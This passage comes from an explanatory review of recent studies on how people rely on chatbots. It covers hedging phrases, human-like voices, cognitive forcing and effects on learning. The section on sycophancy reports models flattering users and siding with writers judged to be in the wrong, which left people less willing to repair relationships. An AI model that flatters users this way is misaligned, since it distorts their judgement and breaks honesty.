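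People also need to know how to respond to a warning. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that picks out doubtful passages in a long answer, explains the doubt and suggests a response. In a small study of 18 people, users checked text more efficiently with the tool than with plain confidence cues.

### Whether "very likely" means very likely

Most chatbots express uncertainty in words, which helps only if models use those words roughly as readers understand them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, took human interpretations of 115 such phrases from earlier research, then fitted a probability to each phrase based on how often GPT-4o's answers were correct. People read "very likely" as about 85%, but the best-fitting value for GPT-4o's answers to a set of science questions was about 36%.

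The published values for GPT-4o run from exactly 0 for "likely" to exactly 1 for "absolutely certain", and those in between are all multiples of 1/31. This pattern suggests rescaling, so the value for "very likely" probably doesn't mean that GPT-4o was right only 36% of the time when it used that phrase. If the values were rescaled, they are a better guide to the order of the phrases than to probabilities. The order is still strange, because "very likely" falls well below "I think".

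A more useful result for readers is that the models' phrases, taken with their human meanings, separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, where the AUROC was 0.41, so readers who used its stated confidence to pick out right answers would have done worse than chance.

Models might still use hedging phrases consistently, but with their own meanings, which users could learn. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each phrase, they calculated the model's average internal confidence when it used the phrase in one task, then checked whether that average held for new questions and other tasks. For GPT-5, it was off by 0.11 on new questions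 from the same task and by 0.26 on other tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models ranked phrases in a similar order across tasks, but largely because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of any hedge as a phrase. Without it, the rank correlation for the open model Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether a model hedges at all therefore seems to be a better indicator of its confidence than which hedge it uses.

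Part of the problem is that models struggle to put numerical predictions into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions and asked them to describe each using a fixed list of phrases. The models usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but their choices often didn't follow the numerical order, as when a model calls one event "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely". They were even worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was. Giving them the relevant summary figures directly did not solve the problem. Six of the nine models were small open ones, so the results may overstate or understate how well the larger systems that most people use would perform.

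### Human-like speech and voices

Words such as "I'm not sure" also make a system sound like a person, which might raise reliance in several ways. First-person speech suggests that someone with knowledge and a view stands behind the answer. Warmth suggests good intentions, and a voice adds pace, pauses and pitch, which listeners take as signs of certainty. But human-like speech can also reduce reliance. Kim and colleagues found that first-person expressions of doubt reduced it more than impersonal ones.

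*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) compared a human-like voice with a machine-like one. Its 81 participants read a description of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses. They then heard a scripted AI recommendation that agreed or disagreed with them, and chose again. Participants rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy, but it had no significant effect on how often they changed their diagnosis, how confident they were or how long they took. They changed their diagnosis far more often when the AI disagreed with them (45.7% of trials) than when it agreed (1.2%).

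The study is fairly good evidence that the voice did little to people's confidence. It is weaker evidence about switching, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. The human-like voice also included audible breaths and German hesitation sounds ("ähm"), which may have made the AI sound less sure and offset some of the effect of its warmth. Participants rated both voices as fairly artificial. Because nobody scored the diagnoses as right or wrong, the experiment measured reliance rather than overreliance.

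*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes a larger randomized test. In it, 804 people imagined being in a dispute and read an AI's reply in either a warm, informal style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style had no significant effect on how far they felt in the right or how willing they were to make amends. In another experiment, with 801 people, telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference. This suggests that labelling AI content may not make people resist bad advice.

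Human-like style therefore has a clearer effect on people's trust than on their decisions. But these experiments cover only a single reply or a short session. Warmth might matter more over months, by bringing people back to a system and making them less inclined to check its output.

### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, changes the content of an answer as well as its tone. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

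In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who used the other model. Even so, people trusted sycophantic models more and were more inclined to use them again.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. About 1,500 people made decisions in a selection of 30 economic tasks, from estimating a tax bill to sharing money with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary model, a model told to be more sycophantic, or no model. The ordinary model was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. But chatting with it brought people who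 leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. In tasks with a correct answer, it raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, a small gain. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected the opposite effect on people's leanings.

The two studies mostly compare different things. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one, and Conlon and Schwardmann agree that the extra sycophancy keeps people closer to their first leaning. Only Conlon and Schwardmann included a group without AI. Their results show that a flattering model can still be better than none if it also raises things people hadn't considered. In their study, 38% of the considerations went against the person's leaning. Advice on personal conflicts may lack such opposing considerations. In an earlier version of Cheng and colleagues' article, *Sycophantic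 AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

The findings on user preferences can be reconciled similarly. People liked a sycophantic model better than one that told them they were wrong, but they found an extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Commercial pressure may therefore keep models sycophantic without making them more so.

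A gain in average accuracy can hide overreliance. Sycophancy does the most harm when a person starts out wrong and the AI agrees, but measures based on whether people switch answers miss these cases. In the voice experiment, agreement alone raised people's confidence by almost one point on a seven-point scale, although the AI would have agreed with whichever diagnosis they picked.

### Answering before seeing the advice

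Cognitive forcing is meant to change how people approach an AI's advice without changing the advice itself. The interface might make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, or make them wait to see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs in 2021 on 199 US adults, using an AI that recommended decisions but did not generate text. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) recounts that these designs reduced overreliance, but people liked them less. The designs that reduced overreliance most got the worst ratings.

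People understandably dislike forcing because it takes effort on every question, including the many where the AI is right and the effort gains them nothing. A company that competes for users has little reason to add it. Riva and colleagues propose requiring a first answer only from people whose competence is below a preset level, but they present this as a hypothesis to test.

The judge-advisor design is itself a form of cognitive forcing, since it makes everyone answer first. Experiments that use it may therefore understate how readily people accept wrong answers in everyday use, where they usually ask the chatbot before forming their own answer. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants' opening messages told the model by default which way they were leaning, and its arguments tilted in that direction, a form of sycophancy. A first answer is probably a better check on the AI if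 the person writes it down without telling the chatbot.

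## What AI use does to skills and critical thinking

People who get an answer from an AI miss the practice of working it out, so even a chatbot that never made a mistake could leave its users less able to work without it.

*Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) separates performance from learning. Performance is what people do during a task with whatever support they have, while learning is a lasting change that lets them retain a skill and transfer it to new problems. A student who crams can do well on tomorrow's test and remember little of the material later. Unassisted performance is how well someone does once the AI help is removed. A test given a few minutes later measures unassisted performance but provides little evidence of learning. Deskilling means losing a skill, and "never-skilling", a term Riva and colleagues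 take from medical education, means failing to acquire it.

Researchers also confuse learning with task performance. Yan and colleagues point to a meta-analysis of 69 studies that was meant to measure "student learning" and reported a large benefit from ChatGPT and similar tools. The reported benefit was in academic performance, which they think mostly reflects success on the task at hand.

Cognitive offloading means using an outside tool to reduce one's own mental work. Some offloading, such as writing a shopping list, raises little concern. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) argues that the harm depends on what people hand over. A student who asks how to approach a problem still practises solving it, while one who asks for the complete solution misses the practice the exercise was meant to provide.

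Skill loss and overreliance could also reinforce each other. A programmer who rarely debugs gets worse at spotting bugs in AI-written code, accepts more of them, and has more reason to hand over the next task. Some evidence supports parts of this cycle. More able participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments resisted wrong advice better, and Maier and colleagues found that people with less confidence in their own ability asked an AI for complete answers more often. But these are correlations from separate short experiments, and neither study followed participants through the whole cycle.

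### Taking GPT-5 away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct test, with 1,222 people in three experiments. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. It already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Pay didn't depend on right answers, and people could skip any problem.

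| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is unreliable. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but such people in the AI group could pass this filter by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, the filter removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the control group lost its weakest members while the AI group kept most of them. This could account for the entire gap. If everyone removed had failed all three final problems, including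 them would give averages of about 55% with AI and 54% without.

Liu and colleagues fixed the problem in their second experiment. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and only people who failed all three or the attention check were excluded. That removed similar shares of both groups, 11.7% and 12.9%. The control group also got a sidebar with worked examples, which disappeared when the AI did. The gap shrank to 6 points, or about one fewer solved problem for every six people. The rise in skipping was small enough that it could be chance (p = 0.24).

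The third experiment used practice reading questions for the SAT, a US college admission test. The AI group did clearly worse and skipped clearly more questions, although Liu and colleagues also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

In all three experiments the extra skipping is about half the size of the drop in solved problems, so some of the deficit may come from people not trying rather than being less able. "Deskilling" seems the wrong word, since adults don't forget fractions in ten minutes. The control group had just practised on 11 or 12 problems that many AI users had not worked through, and one of the three final fraction problems was an exact repeat of a practice problem. Losing a helper halfway through a task may also annoy people. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so we don't know whether the gap would have lasted until the next day.

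In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. Asking for answers may not have caused this gap, because people chose how to use the AI. The 12% who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, even though neither group had any AI help. The AI can't have caused that difference, so the people who ignored it were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. The answer-seekers may likewise have been worse at fractions or less motivated. The groups had similar pretest scores, which is some evidence that they were comparable, but three easy problems would not reliably detect such differences.

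### Students, programmers and endoscopists

In a field experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned the kind of help students had while practising maths: ordinary GPT-4, a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, or no AI. The random assignment allowed a causal comparison. Riva and colleagues report that ordinary GPT-4 raised practice grades by 48%, but students who had used it scored 17% lower than the no-AI group on a later exam without it. The hint-giving version largely removed this loss.

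The 17% fall amounts to 0.19 standard deviations, or only about 5 points on a 100-point scale, according to Contractor and Reyes (2026) in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. With the hint-giving version, the difference was 0.01 standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments, including this one, in which randomly chosen people were steered towards more learning-oriented use of the same AI tool, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes. Those people scored higher on later tests in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. These experiments are much better evidence that how people use AI affects what they learn than any comparison between people who chose to ask for hints and people who chose to ask for answers.

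Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library in a 35-minute task, some with a GPT-4o assistant. On a quiz without AI straight afterwards, the AI group averaged about 50% and the others 67%. The size of the gap is very uncertain because the sample was small. The standardized difference was 0.74, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 1.3 if the groups were equal in size. The developers didn't lose a skill, since none of them knew the library beforehand. If the gap lasted, it would be a case of never-skilling.

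The colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) comes closest to showing deskilling among experts, though its AI marks possible polyps on the screen rather than generating content. The study compared colonoscopies that endoscopists did without AI before and after their centres began using it routinely. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. A drop that size is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the study didn't assign AI use at random, and the patients examined without AI or the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods. A loss of skill is plausible and would matter a great deal, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish it.

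### Evidence on critical thinking

The evidence on critical thinking is weaker than the attention it gets suggests. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers. According to Riva and colleagues, those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking when they used it, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. These self-reports describe how people experience their work and can't show whether anyone became a worse thinker. Thinking less hard about a task that the AI does well may also be sensible.

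Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people and found that frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking. Their greater offloading of mental work statistically explained part of this link. The journal has since published a correction to the article. The survey measured everything at one time, so it can't show whether AI use or weaker critical thinking came first. Weaker critical thinking could plausibly come first. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people who enjoyed effortful thinking less asked for complete answers more often, which suggests that some people turn to AI because they dislike it.

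The most famous study is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), from MIT. Over four months, 54 people wrote essays in three sessions, each using an AI model, a search engine or no tool, while researchers recorded their brains' electrical activity. Eighteen people came back for a fourth session, in which the AI users wrote alone and the people who had written alone used the AI model. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that AI users had the weakest connectivity between brain signals, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. These effects didn't fully disappear when the AI users wrote alone. The researchers concluded that prolonged use may impair learning.

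Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, raise objections that are hard to dismiss:

- **Sample size:** By their calculation the design needed about 159 people. That assumes a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, which is stricter than the usual 80%, but 54 is still small, and 18 is very small.
- **Number of tests:** Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 analyses of the brain data and did not make clear how they corrected for this. Without a correction, about 50 in 1,000 would look significant by chance alone.
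- **Contradictory reporting:** The results section and the discussion disagree about which group quoted better in the fourth session.
- **Meaning of the measures:** Weaker connectivity can reflect a shift of attention or strategy, and quoting a sentence is not the same as understanding an argument.

The quoting result is also less surprising than it sounds, because people rarely remember sentences they didn't write. Search-engine users quoted about as well as people with no tool, so outside help in general doesn't seem to be the problem. The study is a good reason to run a larger one, but it provides little evidence of lasting damage.

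A randomized study by Fan and colleagues (2025) is more informative, though it covers a single session. It gave 117 university students either ChatGPT or another form of support. Students with ChatGPT improved their essays more, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how much they learned or how well they could apply that learning elsewhere. Together, these studies don't establish that using AI reduces people's ability to think critically.

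### When unassisted work improves

Some experiments have produced the opposite of Liu and colleagues' result. Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 physics undergraduates take one lesson with an AI tutor and another in an active-learning class. Riva and colleagues report that students learned more with the tutor, in less time. The researchers had built the tutor around teaching principles, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots. The experiment also covered only two lessons, and students were tested immediately after each.

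Contractor and Reyes gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. About half were allowed to use an ordinary chatbot. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the students allowed to use the chatbot scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others (0.28 standard deviations). A week later they were 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations), although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

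The gain on the first test may be overstated, because more students in the AI group admitted to using forbidden resources during it. Excluding everyone who admitted this cuts the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody reported cheating on the test a week later, so that result is less likely to be distorted by cheating, though it is also less precise. Students who had the AI write for them lost their advantage within the week, while those who used it to explain things kept most of theirs. This fits the pattern in the steering experiments, but only seven students had the AI write for them.

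Contractor and Reyes also found an average gain when they pooled 14 other student trials that compared AI access with no AI on unassisted tests. The gain was 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.29. The pool includes Bastani and colleagues' trial as one of the negative results. It excludes studies of working professionals and general online participants, so it leaves out the work by Shen and Tamkin and by Liu and colleagues. Many of the pooled studies also used tutors or structured lessons, so 0.19 isn't an estimate of what happens when students use AI however they like.

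Two differences probably explain much of the disagreement. One is what the AI's output contains. A student can learn from reading an explanation of gene editing because it includes the facts on the test, but the answer to a fraction problem doesn't teach the steps needed to solve the next one.

The other is time. The Middlebury students spent almost the same time on the task with or without AI, since they had little else to do in the laboratory. At home, they could have finished early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) in which the exam losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on their homework as students without AI did equally well on the exam.

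Evidence from workplaces is similarly mixed. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant trained on the chats of its best performers. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Riva and colleagues note that they kept part of this gain when the system went down, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions, which served as good examples.

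A 2026 paper by Autor and colleagues reports on a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms. With the AI, junior lawyers' drafts improved more than senior lawyers' did. But on a later task without AI, according to Riva and colleagues, the advantage was mostly among the seniors, and the juniors showed no gain on average. Perhaps the seniors knew enough to see why a suggestion was good. The juniors' lack of gain isn't evidence of deskilling, but a firm that looked only at the AI-assisted drafts would have wrongly concluded that its juniors were learning the most.

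This trial warrants caution. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), its preregistered plan, allowed for up to 350 lawyers and put about two-thirds of them in the AI group, partly to meet Google's goals for gaining users of the product. The trial had 133 lawyers, split by seniority, so the comparison groups without AI must have been small.

### Telling people how they use the AI

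If how people use AI matters, one remedy is to withhold answers, as the hint-giving tutor did, but users can get around that by opening another chatbot. Maier and colleagues instead tried to change what people ask for, in an experiment they ran in August 2026 and published in September. Its 704 participants in the UK practised fractions and then took a test without AI. The assistant gave a complete answer only when explicitly asked.

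After each practice problem, some participants saw a short AI-written message with metacognitive feedback, meaning feedback about one's own thinking. It described how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their understanding on the next problems. Others earned fewer points for a right answer if they had asked for more help: 10 points with no help or general guidance, 5 after asking for an intermediate result, and 1 after asking for the full solution. Some participants got both.

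Feedback roughly halved the odds that a participant would ask for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem (odds ratio 1.51). In raw scores, the groups with feedback solved about 65% of the test problems, and the AI groups without feedback solved about 60%. The points scheme made people use the assistant less, but it didn't significantly reduce requests for complete answers, and it didn't improve test scores.

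The feedback result is promising, but the evidence for it is limited. Maier and colleagues used preregistered one-sided tests. With ordinary two-sided tests, both p-values would be slightly above 0.05. Feedback also only brought people back to the level of the group that had practised without AI, which solved 65%.

In this experiment, people with the assistant and no intervention scored 62%, not significantly lower than the 65% scored by people without it. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out the 6-point gap that Liu and colleagues found. There is also good reason to expect a smaller effect here, since fewer than 40% of the people with plain AI access ever asked for a complete answer, perhaps because they had to ask explicitly, or because they knew from the start that they would be tested without AI.

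Almost all of this evidence covers minutes, days or a few weeks. In an eight-week trial in Sierra Leone, one of the 14 that Contractor and Reyes pooled, maths classes using a guided version of Google's Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations. The patent lawyers' trial lasted three months. Neither trial was long enough to show whether a professional who has used AI every day for five years can still do the job without it. A convincing study would test people's unassisted skill before they start using AI, assign AI use at random, and test them again over several years. It would also need a control group willing to go without AI throughout. Such a group may be hard to recruit, since more than 80% of students at Middlebury were already using AI when Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment in spring 2025.
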